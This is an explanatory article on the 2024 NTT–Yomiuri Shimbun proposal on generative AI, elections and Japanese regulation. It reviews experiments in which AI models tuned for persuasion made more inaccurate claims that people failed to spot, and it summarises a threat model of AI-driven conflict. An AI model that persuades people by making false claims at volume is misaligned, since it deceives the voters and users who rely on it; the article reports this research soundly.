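# The 2024 proposal by NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun on generative AI and democracy

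## Who wrote the proposal and what rules Japan had for AI

On 8 April 2024 the telecommunications company Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT) and the publisher of the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun issued a short joint proposal on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. They asked for binding law on the use of generative AI in elections and security, and for looser rules elsewhere. In *Yomiuri Shimbun, NTT Announce Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*, Yomiuri Shimbun and NTT (2024) described the document as the latest version of a proposal that had come out of a joint study, and promised further recommendations.

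In the proposal's best-known sentence, early in the English text, NTT's *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*, the companies warned that if generative AI goes unchecked, in the worst case "democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars." The Japanese version, NTT's *生成 AI のあり方に関する共同提言* (2024), has "wars and the like". A Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, quoted the line without its opening words, "There is a concern", and called the document a manifesto, as the press often has since. The companies were less hostile to the technology than that sentence suggests. In the next sentence they called AI "already indispensable to society", and they later warned that productivity might fall if people came to dismiss all AI as untrustworthy.

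### The two sponsors

NTT is the former state telephone monopoly, and the Japanese government is still its largest shareholder. NTT lists the Minister of Finance as holding 36.05 percent. Under the law that governs NTT, the Minister of Internal Affairs and Communications approves its business plan, most recently in *Approval of the FY 2026 Business Plans of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone* (2026). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) is also one of the two ministries that write Japan's AI guidelines for companies.

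NTT itself sells a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) called tsuzumi. NTT built it to use less computing power than its American rivals and to work better in Japanese. Its researchers describe a future in which many small models with different characteristics work together in place of one huge one. Tsuzumi went on sale on 25 March 2024, two weeks before the joint proposal appeared, so NTT was proposing rules for a market it had just entered. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the company was aiming for more than ¥100 billion (about $670 million) a year from this business by 2027. NTT launched a successor, tsuzumi 2, in October 2025 (NTT, 2025).

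The Yomiuri is Japan's most widely read newspaper, with a morning circulation of about six million. According to the report in To Vima, its conservative editorial line helped push the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) towards higher military spending and a closer alliance with the United States under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and his successors. The paper had been publishing concerns about AI for some time, including in a December 2023 editorial that warned AI models could teach people to make weapons and pointed to fake videos of politicians.

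NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun both belonged to the Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership before they had a joint study. The partnership is behind Originator Profile, a Japanese technology that attaches verifiable information about the publisher to online content. According to The Japan Times (2023), itself a founding member, the Yomiuri was among the other founders in December 2022, and the Keio University professor Jun Murai was chairman. NTT had joined by mid-2023. The joint proposal recommends Originator Profile by name.

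### The study group and Keio University

The joint study began in autumn 2023. Researchers from Keio University, a private university in Tokyo, guided a study group of executives from the two companies. The joint proposal names Keio's Cyber Civilization Research Center as its secretariat and lists two people there: Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor of constitutional law, and Tatsuya Kurosaka, a project associate professor in the graduate school of media and governance.

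The sponsors say only that the centre "will support" the companies' studies and proposals. The centre's own notice, Keio University Cyber Civilization Research Center's *Contributed "Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI"*, credits Yamamoto and Kurosaka with having "contributed" the statement that the companies issued. Neither description establishes who drafted which passage, but the text overlaps so closely with Yamamoto's earlier writing that "secretariat" probably understates his role.

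Yamamoto was not a detached outsider either. The same Keio centre supervises the development of Originator Profile, according to the Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership. He had also just chaired a panel on democracy in the digital age for the company that runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo Japan. The panel's final report, LY Corporation's *デジタル時代における民主主義を考える有識者会議 最終報告書* (2024), was published on 15 March. In June 2024 Keio opened a research hub on technology and human dignity, the X Dignity Center, with Yamamoto as one of four directors. In *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities* (2024), Yamamoto announced that its first advisers would include the Yomiuri's president, Toshikazu Yamaguchi, and NTT's chairman, Jun Sawada. Yamaguchi now chairs the board, according to X Dignity Center's *Advisory Board*. The centre has continued to make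 the argument since, most recently in a January 2026 paper on news organisations, X Dignity Center's *AI時代の報道機関のあり方に関する提言* (2026).

### Where "information health" came from

The joint proposal begins with the attention economy, a market in which online services earn money by capturing people's attention, whatever the quality of what they show. The companies expected "concepts such as information health" to become established as part of the solution. Both ideas had appeared in Yamamoto's work more than two years earlier.

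In January 2022 Yamamoto and Fujio Toriumi, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, published a "digital diet declaration", Toriumi and Yamamoto (2022), in *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて* (roughly, "Toward a wholesome platform for speech"). Citing *The Attention Merchants* by the American legal scholar Tim Wu, they argued that when information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce, and services compete for it and measure their success in page views and time on site. They also drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, reflexive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Content that triggers reflexive thinking earns money whether or not it is true. Toriumi and Yamamoto feared that this market, if left alone, would wear down the deliberate thinking that democracy needs.

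Their remedy borrowed terms from nutrition. They first defined information health as having some "immunity" to fake news, meaning critical ability, gained through a balanced intake of varied information. They wanted platforms to publish the mix of content they serve, much as food makers print calories on a packet. Users could take a voluntary "information check-up", modelled on the Japanese custom of a full medical examination. During election campaigns, platforms would be required to switch to an "election mode" that gives space to the parties' policies and makes careless resharing harder.

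The evidence for these arguments was uneven. Toriumi and Yamamoto acknowledged in a footnote that careful empirical research was still needed on their claim that personalised feeds speed up political polarisation. They cited a 2019 book whose title means "The internet does not divide society".

In May 2023, the two men and fourteen co-authors issued a second version, *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), which added generative AI to the argument. They argued that readers of machine-written text cannot tell what they are "eating", because the answers look plausible and often show no sources. They compared it to a tasty poisoned apple. They also warned of an "information tsunami", in which someone uses the technology to mass-produce realistic fake news and swing public opinion. Their remedies now included Originator Profile. They also widened their definition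 of information health. Yamamoto explained in *「健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0」の公表（5月29日）について* that they had the World Health Organization's definition of health in mind.

Yamamoto presented the same diagnosis to a government panel on the health of online information. His slides, *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会 報告資料*, compared removing individual falsehoods to a game of whack-a-mole in which more moles come up unless someone improves the soil. One of his examples was the link between false posts after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024 and the advertising money that the social network X shares with its users.

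However, the joint proposal differs from this earlier work on binding law. In 2022 and again in 2023, Yamamoto and his co-authors called strict, uniform legal regulation of platforms premature because they thought it could stifle innovation and lead to state censorship. Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024) still judged a hard-law approach "neither appropriate nor effective" at that stage in *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech*, the English edition published in October 2024, half a year after the joint proposal. Yamamoto also has a constitutional reason for caution. Japan's Supreme Court has held that people have a freedom to encounter varied opinions and information, but Yamamoto argued in *補足コメント（情報的健康）* that the state must not force a balanced information diet on anyone.

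The joint proposal, by contrast, called for hard law "without hesitation" in the riskiest fields. The two positions are compatible if the proposal is read narrowly, as a call for statutes on particular uses of generative AI and not on platforms in general. A Japanese constitutional lawyer might also naturally make an exception for elections, since Japan already regulates campaign speech more tightly than other speech. The information-health papers contain no such precedent for security, and the call for hard law there seems to have come from elsewhere.

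### Four kinds of rule

The joint proposal uses a few terms from the study of regulation. Hard law is binding legislation that the state can enforce. Toriumi and Yamamoto used the example of Japan's Public Offices Election Act, which limits the use of campaign vehicles and bans candidates from canvassing door to door. Soft law consists of guidelines and codes, such as Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, that the state expects organisations to follow but cannot punish them for ignoring.

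Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims and industry helps to write and apply the detailed rules. The sponsors wanted soft law of this sort, with the media and other industries drawing up joint rules until parliament could legislate, though they cited no existing Japanese example. Under agile governance, the authorities keep revising the rules as a technology changes. The Japanese government was already doing this, at least on paper, when the sponsors recommended it, because its ministries had designed the AI Guidelines for Business as a "living document".

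### Japan's rules in the spring of 2024

Japan had no binding law specific to AI when the joint proposal came out. General laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, applied to AI. Companies also had two sets of voluntary rules.

In 2023 Japan held the presidency of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, and led talks on advanced AI known as the Hiroshima AI Process. By December the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct, which the Japanese government summarised in *Outline of the draft "AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024), by MIC and METI, the economy and industry ministry. Under these, developers of the most advanced systems should identify and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Where technically feasible, they should also use watermarks or similar methods so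 that people can recognise AI-generated content.

The other set was domestic. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council concluded that the spread of generative AI called for a review of the three existing guidelines, from 2017, 2019 and 2022. MIC and METI merged them into one draft and opened it to public comment on 20 January 2024. They received 3,947 opinions in a month, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024). They took the results to their expert groups on 14 March and published the final version on 19 April. The joint proposal came out seven weeks after the comment period closed and eleven days before the final version.

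The guidelines sort companies into those that develop AI, those that provide it as a service and those that use it in their business. Ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, apply to all three. Companies should match their effort to the size and likelihood of the risk, and each decides for itself how to comply.

Under the draft's first principle, keeping AI "human-centric", companies were to recognise the growing risk that AI-generated disinformation could destabilise society, and to take "necessary countermeasures". So by January 2024 the government had officially acknowledged much of what worried NTT and the Yomiuri, but had left the response to companies. The draft also excluded people who use AI outside business, so a private citizen who faked a video of a candidate would not have been covered. For a sponsor concerned about elections, this is a serious gap,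 which a better-written code for companies would not close.

### The European comparison

The European Union had chosen binding law: its institutions reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, a few weeks before the joint proposal. According to the report in To Vima, the law requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate their safety and notify regulators of serious incidents. It was also set to ban AI that reads people's emotions in schools and workplaces.

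Some of these duties closely resemble the Hiroshima code, which also calls for developers to evaluate risks and report incidents. Developers could ignore the code without breaking the law, whereas the EU was giving its regulators the power to enforce its rules. The difference matters less for a Japanese company that also sells in Europe. NTT reports in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme under the G7 process, that it bases its worldwide definitions of AI risk on both the EU act and Japan's guidelines.

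In their joint proposal, NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun admired the EU's AI Act and its laws on personal data, online services and digital markets as parts of a deliberate strategy to both control and promote AI. "Japan does not have such a strategic and systematic data policy," they wrote. They expected that creating one would take a long time and meet many obstacles, and that even narrower laws would be hard to pass immediately. In the meantime, they wanted stronger soft law, and wanted legislation prioritized in areas where they thought mistakes could not be undone.

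## How the proposal says generative AI could bring down democracy

The joint proposal consists of bullet points, and the argument behind its warning of war runs through several of them. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Generative AI writes fluently but unreliably. It "lies with confidence", and since anyone can use it and follow its answers, it easily fools people.
2. Journalists and academics, who check facts for a living, lose the pay and recognition that made the work worth doing.
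3. The attention economy spreads the worse material, and bad information drives out good.
4. People stop trusting one another, and trust in society as a whole fails.
5. In the worst case, democracy and social order collapse and wars follow.

NTT and the Yomiuri gave no probabilities or dates for any of this and described no cases. They went from damaged trust in one sentence to collapse and war in the next, without explaining why a distrustful society would go to war.

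The companies also worried about a backlash against all AI that would lower productivity. Such a backlash would make deception harder, because it is hard to use AI text to fool people who dismiss all of it. Both harms could still happen together if people kept falling for AI content they failed to recognise while shunning the AI tools they knew about. The companies did not discuss this tension.

### What the companies meant by "out of control"

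The English text uses the phrase "out of control" four times, three of them to describe the relationship between AI and the attention economy. NTT and the Yomiuri did not mean machines that pursue goals of their own, as readers familiar with other debates about AI might assume. The Japanese version uses the formula "AI×AEの暴走", in which AE stands for attention economy and the last word, *bōsō*, is the one a Japanese speaker would use for a runaway car.

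NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun traced the attention economy to the basic design of computing, in which every system treats the individual as its unit of use. In their view, services have become too focused on individuals, and this has already damaged people's autonomy and dignity. They argued that generative AI would speed up this process, without any AI system escaping human control.

The two language versions differ on how lasting the problem is. The English heading reads "Humans cannot fully control this technology", but the Japanese heading begins with 現状では ("at present"), which the translation omits. The companies listed the same defects under both headings: invented answers, bias, toxic output, the reuse of people's inputs for training, the infringement of rights through data scraping, and the difficulty of judging AI output. Without "at present", the heading sounds like a claim about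 human ability in general rather than about the products of 2024. Morris (2024) followed the English wording in *'Social order could collapse, resulting in wars'*, telling readers of Fortune that the companies thought humans incapable of fully controlling the technology.

The translator is only partly responsible, because the closing outlook of the Japanese text repeats, without a qualifier, that humans cannot fully control generative AI. It is unclear whether the companies thought the problem was temporary.

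### How easily AI fools people

The unreliability is well documented. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists graded more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details.

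The assistants were improving, however. In their full report on 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, the EBU and BBC compared the BBC's results with those of an earlier BBC study and found that the share of answers with significant issues had dropped from 51 to 37 percent. Including the words "at present" would therefore have helped English readers.

How well people can tell AI content from real content depends heavily on the content. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 50,444 people correctly labelled about three quarters of both the synthetic and the authentic photographs. Pavão (2025) deliberately chose hard cases for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 165 users got 54 percent right, barely better than guessing. Participants in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* recognised only 20 percent of faces made with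 ChatGPT as synthetic. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, ordinary Japanese readers also had trouble telling machine-written Japanese text from human-written text, although statistical measures of writing style separated the two.

Video results vary just as much. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people watched 36 clips, half of them real, and judged 60 percent correctly. They caught 79 percent of the clips in which software had animated a still image, but only 43 percent of those it had generated from a written prompt. Yet animated stills can also be the hardest to catch. In *DF26* (2026), viewers called 25.2 percent of one generator's animated stills fake, and 24.0 percent of the genuine videos, so they could not tell the two apart. The choice of generator probably explains much of why the two experiments differ, and anyone who wants to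 deceive will choose a generator whose videos are harder to detect.

### How far AI changes minds

Other experiments measure what people believe, rather than whether they can spot a fake. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 percent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate, which comes close to what the companies meant by lying with confidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less than training and prompting. That fits poorly with the companies' idea that the trouble starts when computers tailor content to individuals, though the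 study tested chats, not personalised feeds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for typically 14 minutes, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

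The AI won by making a large number of claims. In a normal conversation it made about 37 that someone could check. When the researchers held it to the speed and message length of a human typist, it made about 12, and it lost its advantage over the same debaters, who had by then been coached for a rematch. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so "easily fooled" seems a fair description of people in this situation.

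Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Even a temporary effect could support the companies' claim that unrestricted AI in elections could do irreversible damage, because it only needs to last until polling day to change a result that will stand after most opinions have drifted back.

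Changing someone's opinion may also have little to do with getting them to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI models urged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The AI changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A party might therefore find such AI more useful for getting its own supporters to vote than for winning over other parties' voters.

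The researchers pointed out a large limitation, which is that they paid people to talk to a machine about politics, and few voters will do that for free. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the main obstacle to this kind of influence may be getting people to engage at all.

### Who gets paid and what spreads

That bottleneck makes the attention economy more important to the companies' argument than the quality of any chatbot. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A crude fake that a feed shows to a million people could have more effect than a skilled AI debater with a hundred listeners. So the companies were probably right to put the attention economy first among their three main points. But they offered no evidence that feeds favour AI material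 over better material, and experiments with paid, one-to-one conversations cannot provide it.

The NTT Japanese text bases its claim that bad information drives out good on Gresham's law, a rule about coinage. If the law makes people accept clipped and full-weight coins at the same face value, they spend the clipped coins and hoard the others. The comparison works where true and false pages earn the same advertising money per view and readers cannot tell them apart. It works less well where readers can choose a source they trust and pay for it. A newspaper with a good reputation might even gain subscribers when fakes are widespread, a possibility the companies did not consider.

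The proposal claims that generative AI can deprive journalists of reward for their work. An assistant that draws on news articles can answer a question without sending the reader to the newspaper, which then earns nothing from that reader. The Yomiuri sells news, so it has an obvious interest in this argument, and its copyright demands follow from the argument.

The size of the loss is harder to establish. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 7 percent of online news consumers use AI assistants for news, rising to 15 percent among those under 25. These figures don't show how many of these people have stopped visiting news sites, or how many others read an AI answer above their search results without opening any of the results. A proper test would compare visits to news sites with and without the AI answer, then measure the effect on the sites'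 revenue. Until that is done, the claim that the incentive to check facts "may collapse" is a plausible forecast about how news sites make money.

Other news organisations have made the same forecast. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Barbara Massing, the German broadcaster's director general, argued that so many faulty answers could undermine confidence in information and ultimately in democracy. Her evidence was the EBU's count of errors, which came from journalists grading answers and did not measure public trust. She also wanted regulation and a fair share of the returns for those whose content AI companies use.

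### Elections in Japan

Since the proposal came out, Japan has held several elections in which people complained of AI fakes, but the reports include no measured effect on the vote.

During the upper-house campaign of July 2025, a sitting member from the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party objected to a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling the candidate's said things the candidate had not said, according to a Jiji Press report, The Nation's *2025 POLLS* (2025). The report also covers a video that falsely claimed Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had threatened a newscaster, which its makers produced simply by editing existing footage. Meanwhile, the Democratic Party for the People used AI to find false posts, and Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner, introduced an AI fact-checking service.

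There is even less evidence from the next two contests. *Japan tightens social media rules for elections*, an AFP report in The Star, mentions allegations that people used AI-generated content to smear candidates in the LDP's 2025 leadership contest and the February 2026 general election, but it gives no examples or numbers. Parliament nevertheless passed rules on labelling such content in July 2026.

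The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, judged that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results so far, but that this could change as AI improves. The persuasion experiments since then give some reason to take that possibility seriously. A shift of one or two points would decide a close race and could easily go undetected in a poll.

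### Four thousand comments on energy

The best Japanese example of AI distorting public debate is the consultation on the government's new Strategic Energy Plan, which the cabinet approved in February 2025. The government received a record 40,000 or so comments. According to *AI Bill* (2025), an editorial in The Japan News, the Yomiuri's English-language paper, opponents of nuclear power are believed to have written about 4,000 of them with AI and sent them in bulk. *AI Bill* concludes that specific groups abused AI to distort a system designed to bring diverse opinions into policy.

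The figure comes from the economy ministry, METI, which looked at everyone who had sent ten or more comments. These 46 people had sent 3,940 comments, or about 86 each, according to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), a set of notes on a report in the Sankei newspaper. Together they sent almost as many comments as the government had received in its whole consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business a year earlier. The ministry believed that they had used AI, which can quickly produce many sentences of similar content, although a patient person could do much the same with a template.

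There is little sign that these comments drowned out the rest. *Japan's new 2040 energy targets continue reliance on fossil fuels*, by Japan Beyond Coal, describes how campaign groups urged people to write in and held seminars on the plan's faults, which explains the other 36,000 or so comments. The minister, Yoji Muto, took the total as a sign of high public interest, according to the nuclear industry association JAIF. He also said the government had revised the draft to acknowledge concerns about safety and the handling of spent nuclear fuel.

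The ministry found the bulk senders by counting comments per person. This method works however well the AI writes, but it wouldn't catch someone who uses 86 names. The more lasting harm may be to public consultations, because an official who wants to ignore 40,000 objections now has a respectable reason to suspect them. That would hurt the people who wrote their own comments, and it is close to the loss of trust that the companies feared.

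### From distrust to war

Laboratory experiments provide only weak evidence about trust. Participants in the detection tests also rejected genuine material, labelling 36 percent of the real clips in *Synthetic Realities* as AI-generated. But they knew that some of the material was fake, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling at home. A lasting decline in trust would show up in public surveys that repeat the same questions every year, and the companies cited none.

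Bales explains more fully than the companies did how harms like these could end in catastrophe. In his model, AI causes several separate harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to dangerous weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. These harms interact, so they do much more damage together than they would separately. The combined damage then causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is worse than the companies' worst case, since a country could lose its democracy, or fight a war, and later recover.

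Bales's argument depends mostly on how the harms interact. Some harms weaken a society's capacity to deal with the others, and Bales described four ways this could happen. Inequality and unemployment could produce unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid stretched British hospitals. Rich people, insulated from the damage, might see little reason to act. Disinformation could leave people ignorant, distrustful and unable to agree on what the problems are. Only the last of these resembles the companies' argument.

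Bales also allowed for feedback loops, whereas the companies described a chain of causes running in one direction. In one of his examples, disinformation makes society work less well, unemployment rises, people become alienated, and alienated people are more open to disinformation. A loop like this can turn a modest harm into a serious one, which would help explain how unreliable text could have such large consequences.

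Bales was more careful in his claims than the companies. Like them, he gave no probabilities, but he said explicitly that he was not describing the most likely future. He compared his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will. He also deliberately left out most of the ways AI might help, such as by detecting disinformation. His argument is therefore a reason to study the risk, but not evidence that democracy will collapse.

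He describes two ways that war could result. A society with less capacity to respond might be more vulnerable to other catastrophes, including nuclear war. And if competing groups handed most of their decisions to AI systems that each pursued one group's narrow interests, the groups might waste their resources on conflicts, including wars, that left all of them worse off. Both involve more than distrust. Defending the last step of the companies' argument this way would require adding harms such as mass unemployment, new weapons or AI-driven competition between states, none of which NTT and the Yomiuri discussed.

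## The laws and technologies the proposal asked for

NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun proposed remedies much milder than their warning. Outside elections and security, they asked only for caution, voluntary rules, new technology and a slow overhaul of the law.

### Strict limits in two fields

The companies called their main demand zoning, a term from town planning. A city might allow a factory by the docks but not next to a school, and the companies wanted the law to treat generative AI in a similar way, with different rules for different fields. The government would have to decide which uses were dangerous, but it would not have to judge the models themselves. A firm could use a model to summarise its sales reports with little interference, but a campaign that used the same model to write to voters would face strict limits.

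The companies' first call for limits is more tentative in Japanese than in English. In NTT's Japanese text, it ends with 必要ではないか, roughly "are they not necessary?", a common way to suggest an idea in Japanese policy papers. The English version reads "This implies a need". The closing section of the Japanese text uses the firmer 必要である, "are necessary", although the companies added no argument in between.

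NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun never defined either field, and what they wrote would fit both a modest labelling rule and a near-total ban. A law on AI in elections might cover only fake videos of candidates, or it might also cover a candidate who drafts speeches with a chatbot or a voter who asks one to compare the parties' policies. The companies objected to the "unconditional" use of AI, so they would presumably have accepted some uses under conditions such as labelling.

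"Security" is a little clearer in Japanese, because the proposal's term, *anzen hoshō*, normally means national security. It probably does not cover ordinary cybercrime, though *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government now plans to make providers of advanced AI guard against cyberattacks. The Wall Street Journal's report in To Vima described the companies as wanting laws to protect national security from the abuse of AI. But the companies asked for strong limits on using generative AI within the field of security. Taken literally, that would restrict Japan's own defence ministry, even when an analyst used AI to summarise a foreign newspaper. The Yomiuri probably did not want this, since it has long pushed for a stronger military.

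Restrictions in elections also raise a constitutional problem. Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and forbids censorship, and democracies usually protect political speech most. As To Vima reported, democratic governments were already struggling to regulate AI-powered speech for this reason. The companies wanted to protect "discussion spaces" but didn't address how their proposed restrictions might limit them.

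The legal case for restricting AI in elections depends largely on whether a law restricts a method of campaigning or a message. Japan's Supreme Court has upheld the ban on door-to-door canvassing, which leaves candidates free to make the same arguments elsewhere. The government could defend a limit on AI campaign tools in the same way. But these tools help candidates who can't afford staff, and a broad ban might have stopped Komeito from offering its AI fact-checking service in 2025. A ban on only deceptive content would avoid these problems, but someone would have to judge what was deceptive within a campaign of less than three weeks.

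The easiest law to defend would probably cover only realistic, unlabelled fakes in which a candidate appears to say something they never said. It would not cover the persuasive chatbots in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which didn't need to imitate anyone. The companies would have had to choose between a narrow law that misses much of the danger and a broad one that a court might strike down.

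### The order of action

The Wall Street Journal's report opened by saying that the companies had called for "speedy legislation". This is fair for elections and security, where they wanted hard law "without hesitation". It is misleading for the plan as a whole, because they thought that even narrow laws would be difficult to introduce at once. NTT's Japanese text numbers three steps:

1. The media and other industries lead the way in introducing rules and co-regulation.
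2. Effective technologies are developed and spread.
3. Work proceeds on changing the law.

It isn't entirely clear what the steps apply to. They follow a paragraph on copyright and refer to revising the law, so the companies may have meant them mainly for copyright, in which case election law could be revised sooner. The companies set no deadline for any statute and did not suggest what one should contain.

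The proposal called for the interim soft law to cover both data and the generative AI built on it, and to identify who had a stake in each. Industry can write such rules faster than parliament can pass a bill, but these rules would leave the same gap for private citizens as the AI Guidelines for Business do.

In the long term, the companies wanted Japan to match the European data strategy, which includes three laws besides the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over their personal data. The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act limits how the most powerful platforms can treat their competitors and customers.

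The Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing the companies' complaint about the attention economy. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. The companies cited the law but did not ask for an equivalent Japanese rule. In NTT's English text, they asked only for "individual regulations and effective measures" on AI and the attention economy in the short term.

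NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun were also cautious about AI in compulsory education, which in Japan runs from about age 6 to 15, because they thought many pupils' judgment was too immature for AI use without careful preparation. They wanted schools to weigh the advantages and disadvantages, but proposed no ban, minimum age or legal duty.

### Who bears the risk when AI is wrong

One of the proposal's more concrete ideas concerns "B2B2X" (business to business to X, where X is the final user). Suppose a technology company (the first B) supplies a language model to a bank (the middle B), which uses it to answer questions from customers (X). A customer asks whether there is a fee for repaying a mortgage early. The model wrongly answers that there isn't, the customer repays, and the bank charges ¥300,000.

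Under the companies' idea, the bank would deal with this risk. It could reduce it by restricting the model to the bank's fee schedule and having staff check answers about money. If a wrong answer still got through, the bank would waive the charge and absorb the loss. It might then try to recover the ¥300,000 from the model's maker under their contract, but the customer would not be involved in that dispute.

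This makes sense for a bank, which chose to use the model and has the records to check its answers, but less for a shop with three employees, which can't test a language model and is unlikely to persuade a large technology company to accept liability. It also doesn't help when the user causes the harm. Someone who makes a fake video of a candidate is the X in the chain, but the voters deceived by the video are outside the chain.

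The press again made the demand sound firmer than it was. TelecomTV's *How serious is the GenAI threat to society?* reported that the companies suggested businesses dealing directly with users "need to take responsibility". The companies had asked only for such a framework to be considered.

The companies also wanted several different AIs "of equal rank" that would keep one another in check, so that nobody had to depend on a single system. A user could put the same question to two of them and investigate if the answers differed. If each were wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1 percent of questions. But models often learn from the same websites, which could bring the figure much closer to 10 percent. The companies did not say how to keep the AIs independent, or what equal rank would mean when some models are much more capable than others.

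### Originator Profile

The companies recommended Originator Profile because they thought that laws alone could not protect public discussion. It relies on digital signatures. A publisher signs an article with a secret key, and anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature. In outline, it works like this:

1. Independent bodies verify who a publisher is and sign a digital profile with its name and other details.
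2. The publisher signs its articles and links them to that profile.
3. When a reader opens an article, software in the browser checks both signatures and whether the article still matches what the publisher signed.
4. If the checks succeed, the reader can see who published the article and who vouched for the publisher's identity. If someone has altered the signed text, the check fails.

None of this shows that the article is true, because a newspaper can validly sign a mistaken report. The system also gives readers no reliable way to judge unsigned material, which could be a forgery or an honest eyewitness's video. If platforms began to favour signed pages, small publishers and individuals without a profile might lose readers even when their reports were accurate.

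The partnership that NTT and the Yomiuri had both joined runs the Originator Profile project. When the companies recommended the technology in 2024, the partnership was still testing it with an extension that readers had to add to their browsers. It is unclear how many readers were using it by 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, a draft code for AI companies, the government recommended watermarks and C2PA, an international standard for recording where a file came from. It did not name Originator Profile, leaving it to fall under "other technical measures". The omission is only weak evidence of the technology's standing, because C2PA is better suited to marking AI output.

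### Copyright from 2018 to 2026

The companies wanted copyright law "adapted to the times", with protections that owners could enforce in practice but that would not excessively restrict AI. Japan had already updated its law for machine learning in 2018, when it added Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act. The article lets people use copyrighted works for data analysis, including training AI models, without permission. The official reasoning was that such uses have little effect on the market for the works.

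Japan's copyright exception is unusually broad. Ota and Sasaki (2025), in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*, a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, compared it with three foreign laws. Britain, the EU and Singapore all require lawful access to the work. Britain also excludes commercial analysis, and Singapore's statute rules out getting around a paywall. Japan's exception doesn't require lawful access, so Ota and Sasaki concluded that it probably covers even pirated copies. One Japanese scholar has called the country a "machine learning paradise". However, the prevailing view is that training can still infringe copyright if the resulting AI can reproduce particular works in large quantities.

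The companies listed rights infringement through data scraping among AI's defects, but Japanese law often allowed such scraping. Newspapers have asked for the law to change ever since. In December 2024 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called for a new legal framework, including a revised Copyright Act, according to The Star's *Newspaper body submits public comment to Japanese government*. The government had preferred a flexible mix of law, technology and contracts, but the association thought this was hardly working.

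In June 2025 the association said it was important to let publishers opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may collect. By December it wanted copyright law to make AI companies respect these opt-outs, as *Japan News Media Assn Calls for Protecting Content from AI* reports. It also argued that "zero-click" searches, in which people read an AI answer without visiting its sources, could weaken news organisations and harm the public's right to know.

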